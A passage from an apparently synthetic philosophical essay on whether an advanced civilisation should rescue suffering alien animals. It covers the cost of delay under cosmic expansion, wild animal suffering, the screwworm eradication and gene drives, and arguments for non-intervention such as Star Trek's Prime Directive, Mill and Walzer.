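This condition does not depend on *N* or *s*. More planets increase the suffering that each year of delay allows, but they increase the suffering that a better treatment would prevent by the same factor. If *L* is 500 million years, a delay of a million years is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success from 50% to just over 50.1%.

The amount of suffering affects how many resources an agent should devote to rescue instead of other projects. Greater suffering also makes it harder to excuse a delay that does nothing for the victims, such as postponing the mission to finish a monument. But if the agent is using the time to prepare, it has no more reason to hurry for a trillion victims than for a thousand.

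The mission is urgent because more animals suffer and die every year, and no later rescue can help them. Pearce says that for each of them this is an emergency. But a probe would take centuries or much longer to arrive, by which time nearly every animal alive at the launch would be dead, so the mission could help only later generations. For the planet as a whole, the suffering is more like a chronic illness than a drowning, because one year is a very small part of the 500 million years involved.

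Cosmic expansion causes a further loss by carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones we can see. About three galaxies leave the region each year, or one part in five billion of its volume. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) warned against inferring a "grand strategy of haste" from such losses, because the proportion lost is what matters.

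The table compares Ord's estimates with the suffering a delay would leave unrelieved on a planet with 500 million years of animal life remaining.

| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Relief lost on each planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 20% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 100% |

On these assumptions, continuing suffering is a stronger reason to hurry than the loss of galaxies, by a factor of ten for delays of up to 100 million years. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 nearby galaxies together, so they will stay within reach however long we wait, and the expansion of the universe gives us no reason to hurry there.

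The number of galaxies an agent can reach depends far more on the speed of its probes than on when they leave. Ord points out that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light could, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Pearce's guess that only our local supercluster will ever be accessible roughly fits probes travelling at 2% of the speed of light. If an agent waited a million years and doubled the speed of its probes, it would lose 0.02% of the galaxies to the delay, but the extra speed would let it reach about eight times as many.

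Distance also limits what a rescue could do. Even at the speed of light, probes would take 30 billion years to reach half of the affectable galaxies. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so most of the animals living there now will have no descendants left to save, and the probes would be helping species that have yet to evolve. Some 18 billion of the 20 billion affectable galaxies lie beyond half the radius of the affectable region, too far for a probe's message ever to get home. The senders would never learn whether the treatment had worked there, which is a strong reason to test it nearby first.

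Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it does, his figures still look sound. Like Ord, the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8. Redshift, the stretching of light from receding galaxies, is a measure of distance.

The assumption that dark energy is constant is now less secure. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (March 2025) reported signs that it may change over time, based on data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, whose team has made the largest three-dimensional map of the universe. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts the evidence at between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the data combined, while physicists usually want five before claiming a discovery. There may also be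 a more mundane explanation. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated a universe with constant dark energy but unevenly spread matter, and one of their 20 simulated observers still obtained results consistent with the new ones.

If dark energy changes over time, the deadline for rescue changes too. Constant dark energy would eventually isolate everything from everything else, while evolving dark energy leaves other futures open (Quanta Magazine, *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?*, 2025). Ord notes that there is no limit to the number of galaxies an agent can reach if *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, is above −1/3. In the baseline model of *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025), *w* eventually rises far above that, so delay would put no galaxy permanently out of reach, though the paper regards this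 behaviour as odd and looks for alternatives. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines a model in which the data favour a future that may end with the universe collapsing. That would set a deadline for every rescue, including those in our own galaxy.

### Launching now or looking first

A civilisation that doesn't know whether alien animals exist can stay at home, launch a rescue at once or look for them first. An example with invented figures shows how these options compare. One planet-year is the suffering of all the animals on one planet in one year. The assumptions are:

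- There is a 10% chance that other planets in the galaxy have animals, and a 50% chance that such animals can suffer.
- If they exist and suffer, they live on 1,000 planets, and their suffering would continue for 500 million years after the first probes could arrive.
- A mission launched now has a 50% chance of ending the suffering, a 40% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of doubling it.
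- A mission that studies the planets first begins treatment a million years later. Its chances are 60%, 39% and 1%.

The probability that there is anyone to rescue is 10% × 50%, or 5%. The expected suffering at stake is therefore 5% × 1,000 × 500 million, or 25 billion planet-years. On average, launching now relieves 50% of that suffering but adds an amount equal to 10% of it, for a net benefit of 40%, or 10 billion planet-years. If the agent studies the planets first, the suffering at stake falls to 24.95 billion planet-years, but the net benefit rises to 59%.

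| Expected relief, in planet-years | 1,000 planets | 1 million planets |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| Study first, then treat | **14.7 billion** | **14.7 trillion** |

Studying first is better, and would still be better if the study took 160 million years. Slightly more than half of the gain comes from the better chance of success, and the rest comes from the smaller chance of making things worse. If the study left the agent's chances unchanged, the delay would lose 20 million planet-years for no benefit. With a thousand times as many planets, every figure would be a thousand times larger, but the ranking of the options would stay the same.

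Uncertainty about alien life thus reduces the expected benefit to a twentieth of what it would be if the victims certainly existed. The agent should therefore first find out whether they exist, just as someone who passes a pond in thick fog and does not know whether a child is in it should look before diving in or walking on. Pearce's remark about emergencies applies once the agent knows that there are victims, and until then looking for them is part of helping. The agent may stop looking when no likely discovery would change its decision.

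Observing the animals and preparing to help them can overlap. Travel takes most of the time, so an agent could send probes at once with orders to observe and report. Researchers at home could then design a treatment and transmit it at the speed of light. Even across the whole galaxy, this exchange of messages would take about 200,000 years, or 0.04% of the time the animals have left.

A search might not reveal whether a planet has animals that suffer. A telescope might find oxygen in the planet's atmosphere, but microbes produce oxygen too, and no telescope can detect pain. Even a probe on the surface might leave the agent unsure whether the animals feel anything, and the agent would then have to discount their interests, as Singer suggests. If the probe found only microbes, animals might still evolve from them later.

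Some people will distrust this calculation. In the example, there is a 95% chance that the mission has no one to save, and with enough planets the expected benefit would stay enormous even if the chance of finding anyone were one in a million. Someone averse to such gambles could reasonably refuse to pay for a rescue fleet. They would have less reason to refuse a search, which costs little and would provide evidence about whether there is anyone to save.

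The result depends most on how likely the treatment is to succeed and how likely it is to cause harm. If a rescue were more likely to double the suffering than to end it, staying home would be the best choice, no matter how many planets needed help. The only evidence about such interventions comes from wild animals on Earth.

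## Wild animals on Earth as a test of intervention

Humans are already in something like the position of a cosmic rescuer towards Earth's wild animals. They can reach nearly all of them, have good evidence that many suffer, and once cleared a parasite from the southern United States, Mexico and Central America. Philosophers and biologists still disagree about how much suffering there is in the wild and whether people should do anything to reduce it.

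### The balance of suffering and happiness

Most animals have far more young than can survive. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) reports that an American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a spawning and a common scallop about two million. If a population is roughly stable, each female leaves on average only one daughter that lives to breed. Almost all the other young starve or are killed by predators, most well before they mature. Ng found it hard to imagine that such a life could be good on balance. Because these lives far outnumber the successful ones, he thought suffering probably exceeds happiness in most species.

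Whether happiness outweighs suffering among bullfrogs depends heavily on how long the young suffer when they die. Ng's table lists 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood. Suppose a female lays 10,000 eggs in her life and two of the young survive to replace her and her mate. The other 9,998 die, or about 5,000 for each survivor. If each early death involves one minute of suffering, a survivor needs 5,000 minutes of equally intense happiness to balance it, or about three and a half days. If each death involves an hour of suffering, the survivor needs 208 days. If it involves a whole day, the survivor needs nearly 14 years, which is longer than most wild bullfrogs live.

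Other assumptions change the answer just as much. Many eggs die before they have a nervous system, and if only one in ten develops far enough to feel anything, all these figures fall to a tenth. But the pain of being eaten alive may be much more intense than any pleasure a frog feels. If it is 100 times as intense, it would take almost a year of happiness to balance one minute of that pain for each early death. The death rate alone therefore does not show that frogs' suffering outweighs their pleasure.

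Ng also offered a general proof that avoided guesses of this kind. In his model, animals that succeed in breeding feel enjoyment, animals that fail feel suffering, and both feelings use up energy and tissue. Let *E* be the enjoyment of one successful animal, *S* the suffering of one failure, and *n* the number of failures for each success. If *c* is the amount of resources behind the enjoyment and *d* the amount behind the suffering, natural selection favours the point at which

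*nE*′(*c*) = *S*′(*d*),

where *E*′ and *S*′ are the amounts of feeling that one more unit of resources would add. Suffering uses resources *n* times as often as enjoyment does, so the last unit behind it has to add *n* times as much feeling. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering are equally costly to produce and that each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before. It follows that *d* is smaller than *c*, and that a single failure hurts less than a single success pleases. He called this a kind of "God-made fairness". But he believed that the number of failures would always more than make up for it, so that total suffering, *nS*, would exceed *E*. He named this result the Buddhist Premise.

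Other writers built on Ng's work. Tomasik, under the pen name Alan Dawrst, cited it in a 2009 essay arguing that suffering probably predominates in nature, though he called the matter an open problem in the title. The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta cited both writers in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010), where he argued that the way animals reproduce makes early and painful death the usual outcome, and called for people to intervene where they could.

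Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, withdrew the proof after Zach Groff found an error in it. As the number of failures rises, the suffering of each can shrink enough to more than offset the increase, depending on how quickly the returns diminish. The table applies the model to the bullfrog, with *n* = 5,000, assuming that resources *c* produce an amount of feeling *c*ᵃ.

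| Exponent *a* | One survivor's enjoyment, compared with the suffering of one early death | Balance for the species |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 17 times as large | Suffering is 292 times as large as enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 5,000 times as large | Equal |
| 3/4 | 125 billion times as large | Enjoyment is 25 million times as large as suffering |

All three curves have diminishing returns, so all three meet Ng's original condition. According to the corrected proposition, suffering is certain to predominate if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, but there is no clear evidence that it does or doesn't. The last row would require a frog to enjoy its life 125 billion times as much as a tadpole suffers in dying. This is hard to believe, and seems a better reason to distrust the model than to think that frogs are happy. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, which resembles the relation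 between a stimulus and how strongly people perceive it. Again, either enjoyment or suffering could predominate, though suffering tended to do so in species with more intense experiences. They concluded that evolutionary theory does not settle the question, and that people concerned about wild animals should for now support research and conventional conservation.

The correction does not refute Ng's simpler argument from the number of young, and Horta and Tomasik can still appeal to it. But that argument rests on plausibility and requires an estimate of how bad an early death is.

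A duty to help does not depend on the overall balance of happiness and suffering. A drowning child has a claim to rescue even if most children are happy, and a fawn being eaten by larvae has a similar claim even if most deer enjoy their lives. The balance matters when a remedy would change how many animals live, because adding animals is good only if their lives are good.

### The case for intervening

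In *The Meat Eaters*, a 2010 essay for the *New York Times*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that if suffering is bad for an animal when a human causes it, it is also bad when a lion does, so people have a reason to want predation to end. He concluded that it would be good if carnivorous species gradually died out and new plant-eating ones replaced them, provided this did not cause an ecological upheaval that did more harm than the predators had done. Nobody knows how to meet that condition, so the essay does not support shooting lions now.

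In *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022), Catia Faria argues that we have reason to help wild animals suffering from natural harms whenever we can expect to do more good than harm. Most of us think we should help human victims of floods, famines and diseases, even though nobody has wronged them, and Faria argues that an animal's species is no reason to disregard the same kind of need. The case for cosmic rescue has the same structure, but concerns distance instead of species.

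Kyle Johannsen's *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on utilitarianism. He believes that animals have rights and that humans have a collective duty of beneficence towards them. Because so much of the harm comes from early death, he thinks that rescuing animals one at a time could never achieve much, so he looks to gene editing instead. He argues that, for now, the duty is mainly to do the research that would make such help safe.

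Ng uses a small example to show how having fewer young might raise total welfare. Suppose an animal's life is worth +2 if it grows up and −1 if it dies young. A parent with ten young, three of which survive, then adds 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1 to total welfare. If it had five young and two survived, it would add 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. Ng also found that in a standard model of competing species, the number of animals at equilibrium does not depend on their birth rates. Animals might therefore have fewer young without becoming rarer.

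### Ignorance and backfire

Ecologists often cannot predict how the loss of one species will affect the others. By the 1920s, hunters and rangers had killed off the wolves in Yellowstone National Park. Elk then became so numerous that rangers spent decades trapping and shooting them. An elk that starves over a winter may well suffer more than one killed by wolves.

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves make a general objection to intervention. They accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, but argue that ecosystems are so complex that we have no reason to predict that a large-scale intervention would reduce suffering instead of adding to it. They examine two proposals that use gene editing and find this problem in both.

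Delon and Purves doubt that anyone knows whether intervening would raise or lower total suffering. This is a more serious objection than a warning about side effects, because someone who expects a large benefit and some harm can weigh one against the other. Unknown effects may cancel out, as they did for the drowning toddler, but that reply is not enough here because in an ecosystem the benefit itself is uncertain. An animal that escapes one death will die of something else, and its young will need to eat.

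The objection applies to what people know now. Delon and Purves propose that scientists model how an intervention would affect biodiversity, ecosystems and animal welfare, which is similar to the research Johannsen recommends. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely this research is to succeed. One large intervention has more than 60 years of results, although its purpose was to protect cattle.

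### The eradication of the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat living flesh. A female lays hundreds of eggs in an open wound on a warm-blooded animal. The larvae hatch within about a day and burrow inwards, and the growing wound attracts more flies. Without treatment the animal usually dies. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) infer from human cases that the death is slow and painful.

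Before the eradication, the fly was constantly present in the American South. *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) cites a 1935 government survey that found more than 1.2 million infestations in Texas alone. It also reports estimates that screwworms killed 60% to 80% of the white-tailed deer in Texas in the 1930s and 1940s.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reared huge numbers of screwworm flies, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft. Female screwworms mate only once, so a wild female that mated with a sterile male had no living offspring.

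A simple calculation shows why releasing sterile males can eliminate a fly population. Suppose an area has a million wild flies of each sex, and each female that mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters that live to breed. Aircraft release nine million sterile males each generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males for each wild male |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 |
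| 3 | 131,579 | 68 |
| 4 | 9,480 | 949 |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

In the first generation only one male in ten is fertile, so 100,000 females breed and leave 500,000 daughters. The same number of sterile males then makes up a larger share of all males, so the method works better as the flies become rarer. A generation can take as little as 20 days, according to *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012), a review of area-wide pest control. The method also fails abruptly if too few sterile males are released. With three million instead of nine million, a quarter of the females would breed and leave 1.25 million daughters, so the population would grow.

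After a successful trial on Curaçao in 1954, the campaign began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) gives 1966 as the year of eradication in the United States, but *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* puts the last locally acquired case in the south-west in 1982. The campaign moved through Mexico during the 1980s and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. Mexico and Central America alone cover about 2.5 million square kilometres. From the early 2000s a joint US-Panamanian organisation kept the fly out by dropping millions of sterile males every week over the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia.

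Kaebnick and colleagues know of no substantial environmental damage from the eradication, though they note that biologists have not studied the fly's ecological role well. So people can remove a species from a vast area without visible disaster. It is harder to say how much suffering the eradication prevented. In a stable herd, deaths equal births whatever the cause of death. Without screwworms, a herd of deer can grow until hunger, disease, predators and hunters kill the share that the flies used to kill. The eradication therefore helped wild deer only to the extent that they had better lives or less painful deaths. It probably did help them, because few deaths are worse than being eaten alive over several days, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The benefit is clearer for cattle, because ranchers control the size of the herd.

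The barrier failed in 2023. *Of cattle and humans* (Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer, 2026) links the fly's return to illegal cattle trafficking and ranching, and to reduced monitoring and broken supply chains during the coronavirus pandemic. Panama declared an emergency in July 2023, and the fly then spread north through Central America and Mexico. On 3 June 2026 it turned up in a three-week-old calf near La Pryor, Texas. KEDT reports that by 29 November the USDA had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them in November.

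Officials do not have enough sterile flies to respond. The factories in Panama and Mexico together produce about 200 million a week, and the USDA has had to divert some from Texas to states further west, according to Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026). A new Texas factory, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027. The USDA (2025) plans to produce up to 300 million flies a week there. A Texas animal health official told Marfa Public Radio that supply might be adequate by late 2027 if everything went to plan.

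### Whether to eliminate the species

Releasing sterile flies keeps screwworm out of an area only while the releases continue. In Gene Drive Network's *A Conversation with Maximillian Seunik, Screwworm Free Future*, Seunik, who works for the campaign group of that name, argues that the Americas should look beyond maintaining a barrier indefinitely and turn to new technologies. The fly still lives across most of South America, where the campaign's page, *Screwworm Free Future*, claims it attacks hundreds of millions of animals every year. The page adds that nobody has quantified the suffering of wild animals, but that it probably far exceeds that of livestock.

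Geneticists have several ways to improve on radiation. They have bred a strain in which female larvae die unless their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline. A factory can then release only males, which cost less to rear and need less radiation, so they are fitter and more likely to mate. Males released without sterilisation would pass on the female-killing gene for a few generations. A gene drive would pass it to nearly all offspring for many generations. The entomologist Maxwell Scott, who led the research on a male-only strain, says in Reason's *Flesh-Eating Screwworms Are Back. Gene Drives Could Stop Them for Good* (2026) that eradication with a lethal gene drive would take one-fortieth as many males as the traditional method.

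MIT Media Lab's *Uruguay wants to use gene drives to eradicate devastating screwworms* describes a gene drive that researchers in Uruguay have developed against the fly. In June 2026 the American company Colossal Biosciences proposed one that would make females infertile. The company believes it could clear an infested zone in a year, according to Green Matters' *Engineering Execution* (2026). Kaebnick and colleagues said in 2025 that the technique still needed approval and further research.

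Kaebnick's group of 19 authors, which includes Scott as well as ethicists and conservation biologists, considered whether it would be right to eliminate the fly species altogether. They weighed the suffering of animals, the losses to farmers and the danger to people against the fly's possible usefulness, for instance in limiting the number of deer, and whatever value a species has in itself. Most of them found the case compelling, but they thought that such cases would be extremely rare. They were less willing to eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, because eliminating the parasite would be enough. They opposed using gene drives against rats and mice on islands if there was more than a negligible risk of wiping out those species worldwide.

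The paper also argues that the people who live where scientists release modified animals should normally have the most say in the decision. Full extinction is different, because people elsewhere also have a stake in whether a species exists.

A writer for the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, remains unconvinced because he worries that gene-driven extinction would give humans more control over nature than they are equipped to handle. He cites their poor record of managing it. The worry is reasonable, but it would apply less to an agent that managed nature better.

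### What greater power would change

A far more capable agent could overcome many of these difficulties. It could predict the effects of an intervention better than human ecologists. Some uncertainty would remain, because small causes can have large effects in an ecosystem, but an agent that monitored every habitat could correct its mistakes before they spread. It would be less likely to run short of sterile flies or to stop monitoring a border during a pandemic. It could also make extinction partly reversible by keeping a population in captivity, which Kaebnick and colleagues' definition of full extinction allows.

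Such an agent could manage the risk of intervention backfiring, so Delon and Purves's objection would be much weaker. But the agent might still be unable to tell how much an animal was suffering. Groff and Ng connect that question to the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain how physical processes give rise to experience. Greater intelligence may or may not solve it.

The screwworm campaign also shows that the ability to intervene has to last. The barrier held for about two decades and then lapsed. Continuous treatment has to go on for as long as the animals exist, while a permanent change has to be right the first time. More power makes both easier, but a civilisation that wants to treat a planet and leave would have to choose the permanent change.

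### The value of wildness

The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III would have objected even to a flawless intervention. In February 1983 a bison fell through the ice of the Yellowstone River. Park officials left it to die because their policy was to let nature take its course, and Rolston defended them. He thought that people owe one another help because they live together in a culture, but that wild animals live under natural selection, which a rescuer should respect. Pain and danger are part of the process that made these animals what they are. Cougars helped to make deer alert and fast by catching the slower and less watchful ones.

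Critics such as Faria reply that the bison gains nothing from this. A deer caught by a cougar does not benefit when other deer's descendants run faster. Disease also helped to shape the human immune system, and nobody takes that as a reason to withhold medicine. Rolston can answer that medicine belongs to human culture. This may explain why people owe more to each other than to bison, but it does not show that they should leave a bison to die when they could easily rescue it.

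Still, wildness may have some value apart from the animals' welfare. Many people would regret seeing every forest replaced by a well-run park, even if the animals were happier there. Managing nature more skilfully would not answer this objection, because wildness in Rolston's sense is the absence of control, and an agent that managed every habitat perfectly would leave nothing wild. Removing one parasite would leave most of an ecosystem's wildness intact, whereas Pearce's plan to redesign predators and monitor every habitat would end it. Anyone who accepts that wildness matters must still decide how much agony it can justify, and it seems to justify very little torture-level suffering.

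### Animals as sovereign communities

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that intervention would violate wild animals' own rights. They hold that wild animals form sovereign communities, somewhat like nations, because they find food, avoid danger and raise their young without human help, and usually avoid people when they can. On this view, wild animals have a right to their territory and to run their own lives. Humans may not colonise them, even with good intentions, just as a rich country may not take over a poor one to run it better.

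Donaldson and Kymlicka would let people save a single animal in trouble or stop a disaster that a community of animals could not survive. They reject a general programme to end predation or hunger, because animals would then depend permanently on their managers.

Horta replied in 2013 that most wild communities resemble failed states. If nearly all the children of a human nation starved or died violently, its neighbours would not cite its sovereignty as a reason to stay out. Donaldson and Kymlicka respond that predation and food shortages are normal conditions of life in the wild, and that animals deal with them competently. This is plausible for wolves and elephants, which look after their young and lose relatively few of them, but much less so for bullfrogs. A tadpole that dies in its first week has had no chance to live competently, and no community has tried to protect it.

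Human sovereignty also rests partly on people's ability to decide together how they want to live and to refuse help. Animals can flee a rescuer, but they cannot consider and reject a proposal to rid them of screwworms. A rescuer therefore has to judge what they would want, and it seems safe to assume that a deer does not want larvae in its flesh.

The objection from sovereignty becomes stronger as the rescuer gains power, since an agent that can control everything an animal does threatens its independence more. But such an agent could also help in ways that leave animals more freedom. For example, deer in a region without screwworms still choose where to feed, when to run and which other deer to follow. By contrast, wolves genetically engineered to eat plants would no longer live as wolves do, even if the change were painless.

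## The Prime Directive and the case for leaving other civilisations alone

Unlike wild animals, people in a society with laws, schools and a history can consider an offer of help and turn it down. An outsider who tries to relieve their suffering may wreck their institutions, and they may have their own plans for reform. The best-known rule for these cases is the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, the American television series that began in 1966. It forbids the crews of Starfleet, the exploration service of a future federation of planets, from interfering with the natural development of alien civilisations.

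### Star Trek's rule and Haley's metalaw

The series first mentioned the directive in an episode broadcast in February 1967, but viewers did not see its text until 2021. If a civilisation is below a certain level of development, crews may not reveal who they are, mention space or other worlds, or interfere with its social, cultural or technological development. If a civilisation is more advanced, or already knows about other worlds, crews may open diplomatic relations. They must first study its laws and customs, and they must follow them. They still may not interfere with its social development.

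Lawyers had proposed rules for meeting aliens a decade before Star Trek. In 1956 the Washington lawyer Andrew Haley told a congress in Rome that humanity would need "metalaw", a law for relations between intelligent beings of different kinds. He rejected the Golden Rule because treating aliens as humans like to be treated might injure or kill them. "We must treat them as they desire to be treated," *Time* reported him as saying. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) lists dozens of later proposals. By 1963 Haley wanted no ship to land on an inhabited planet without an invitation. In 1962 E. Conrad Miller proposed a ban on contact with any intelligent species that had not yet achieved spaceflight, which is very close to Star Trek's rule. There is no evidence that the programme's writers knew of his proposal.

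Bohlander (2021), in *Metalaw*, notes that participants in the early debate assumed full equality between humans and aliens. So under Haley's rule, the aliens decide how others treat them, and a rescuer should help if they want help. Under the Prime Directive, others decide for less developed civilisations that contact would be bad for them. But Haley's rule is hard to follow because, as Freitas (1977) points out in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, a rescuer can hardly learn what aliens want without some contact, which may itself do damage.

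In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan expanded metalaw into eleven rules. They include a right to self-determination and a ban on harming other species, but Fasan made helping other species an ethical principle rather than a legal one. A civilisation that did not help other species would therefore break no law, though it might still be acting wrongly.

### Ignorance and the colonial record

An outsider can see a custom but miss what depends on it. Delon and Purves's objection to intervening in ecosystems applies here too, and people, unlike food webs, may also work out what the outsider is doing and resist it. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012) doubts that any visitor could judge, during a brief first contact, whether a society would use new technology wisely. The essay treats this as a problem for the Prime Directive, because a visitor who does not know what is "normal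 and healthy" for an alien culture cannot tell what counts as interfering with it.

In a 1988 episode, Captain Picard appeals to history instead. He says that whenever humanity has interfered with a less developed civilisation, the results have been "invariably disastrous". The Congo is one terrible example. European powers recognised Leopold II of Belgium as its ruler in 1885, after he had promised to suppress the slave trade there. His agents then forced the inhabitants to collect ivory and rubber, and millions probably died. Visitors have also done enormous harm unintentionally, by bringing diseases, which is one reason Brazil has avoided contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon since 1987.

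But interference is not "invariably" disastrous. Health workers from many countries rid the world of smallpox by 1977, with the agreement of the governments concerned. They took no power over the people they treated, unlike Leopold, who profited from his rule of the Congo and answered to nobody there. The colonial record is therefore strong evidence against governing other people for their own good, but much weaker evidence against curing their diseases. A cosmic rescuer might have nothing to gain from conquest, but its word alone would not establish this, since Leopold also claimed to be disinterested.

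### What people gain by helping themselves

Even an outsider with good information and good motives might do harm by succeeding. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill says that a free country generally may not help foreigners who are fighting their own rulers for liberty. He argues that people stay free only if they value freedom enough to defend it, and that the only real test is whether enough of them will face hardship and danger to win it. If foreigners overthrow a tyrant for them, some general or faction will soon take his place. The struggle also teaches people to put their country's interests above their own, so an outsider who spares them the struggle removes their best chance to learn this.

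Mill was making a prediction, and it has sometimes been wrong. West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies under foreign occupation after 1945, although both had some earlier experience of parliaments. His argument also concerns liberty, which people have to maintain by their own efforts, unlike a vaccine, which works whether or not they deserve it.

One can extend the argument from politics to knowledge. Freitas's collection includes a 1977 suggestion by Kuiper and Morris that a civilisation that received all of a superior one's knowledge too early would stop making discoveries and only absorb what it was given. That would be a loss, but a woman who dies of an infection gains nothing from her descendants' pride in discovering antibiotics.

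Help can also make people dependent. In a 2024 episode of *Star Trek: Discovery*, visitors have saved a dry planet with five weather machines, disguised as mountains to avoid breaking the Prime Directive. Four of the machines fail. The inhabitants have built a religion around the fifth, with human sacrifices to bring rain, and they will die out if that machine stops. The story is fiction, but the plan's weakness is plausible, since nobody on the planet could learn to repair machines that the visitors had kept secret. Teaching the inhabitants would have changed their culture more at first but left them less dependent. Freitas reports a similar view from the historian William McNeill, who thought that contact with aliens might have no drastic effects if humanity were free to choose what to accept.

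### Mill's colonial exception

Mill applied his rule only to "civilized" nations. In the passage reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he justifies excluding everyone else by arguing that "barbarians" would not keep to rules in return and were likely to benefit from conquest and foreign rule, as he thought Gaul and Spain had under Rome. He had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India. Mill still held that ordinary morality between individuals applied to such peoples, but he denied that they had any right to independence.

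With this exception, the rule might not restrain a cosmic rescuer at all, since an agent that can cross the galaxy could regard every civilisation it meets, including Victorian England, as Mill regarded India. Myres McDougal and two colleagues, who were among the first writers on space law, made a similar exception in 1963 when they recommended "active colonization" of places thinly inhabited by "people of inferior culture" (quoted in Freitas). The Prime Directive reverses Mill's policy by giving the most protection to the least developed civilisations.

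The exception also fits badly with Mill's own argument, and the rule is more convincing without it. If people learn to govern themselves by struggling for freedom, Indians could learn that way just as Hungarians could, and British rule would deprive them of the chance.

### Self-determination and variety

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a community has a right to work out its own way of life, even if it does so badly. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), he presumes that the state is the arena in which people do this, and concludes that foreign armies must normally stay out of it. He wants to protect the political community that underlies the state. He thinks outsiders should usually assume that a government fits its people, because they know too little about the people's history and loyalties to judge. In *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, Charles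 Beitz, one of his critics, identifies collective self-determination as the central value of Walzer's theory. Donaldson and Kymlicka make a similar claim for wild animals.

Variety among civilisations may be a further reason to leave them alone. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources more efficiently. He expects advanced civilisations to be more like city-states. He is arguing against expansion, not rescue, but he questions whether our descendants would have any right to influence alien biospheres. He also warns that the large forces an empire needs could be turned on its own citizens, and a fleet built for rescue would carry the same risk.

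Ćirković quotes David Hume, who thought that learning flourished best among neighbouring independent states, which limit each other's power and examine each other's opinions before accepting them. If one civilisation made all the others like itself, nobody would be left to notice a mistake in its science or ethics. A rescuer therefore has a good reason to want independent neighbours, especially if it is unsure of its own values.

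But Hume's states traded and argued with one another, which the Prime Directive would prevent. As Centauri Dreams observes, if every civilisation obeyed such a rule, two could speak only if they happened to be at the same level. Hume's argument supports keeping civilisations independent, but not isolating them. Some differences are also not worth preserving, such as slavery on one planet, even if they add to the variety of institutions in the galaxy.

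### When outsiders may step in

Mill and Walzer both allow exceptions to non-intervention. Mill says other countries may step in to restore the balance if a foreign army is keeping a tyrant in power. He thought England and France should have stopped Russia from crushing the Hungarian revolution in 1849. He also allows neighbours to demand a compromise in a civil war that neither side can win soon or without great cruelty. Walzer adds cases of massacre and enslavement, because a government that turns savagely on its own people is no longer evidence of a community governing itself.

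One of Walzer's examples is the crisis that prompted Singer's essay on famine. In December 1971 India invaded East Bengal, defeated the Pakistani army within two weeks and left soon afterwards. Most of the refugees went home. India also had strategic reasons to weaken Pakistan, but Walzer still regards the invasion as a rescue because India's aims matched those of the people it saved.

In 2005 the world's governments agreed on a narrower principle, known as the responsibility to protect. The United Nations' *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) makes each state responsible for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should first help it to do so by peaceful means. They may act collectively only if its authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect the population. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, explains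 that such action must go through the UN Security Council. Ordinary tyranny and poverty do not meet these conditions.

The UN Security Council's approval is meant to stop a powerful state from being the only judge of its own intervention, although the five permanent members can veto action against themselves or their allies. The galaxy has no such council, so a single rescuer would have to decide for itself whether it had met the conditions for intervening.

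### Victims, rulers and asteroids

Critics of non-intervention object that civilisations do not suffer, because they have no nervous system, and that premise 1 of the argument for rescue concerns only sentient beings. Defenders of non-intervention can reply that people care about their culture and may suffer if they lose it. This is true, but it makes the culture's importance depend on what it does for its members, and those it treats worst have the least reason to want it preserved.

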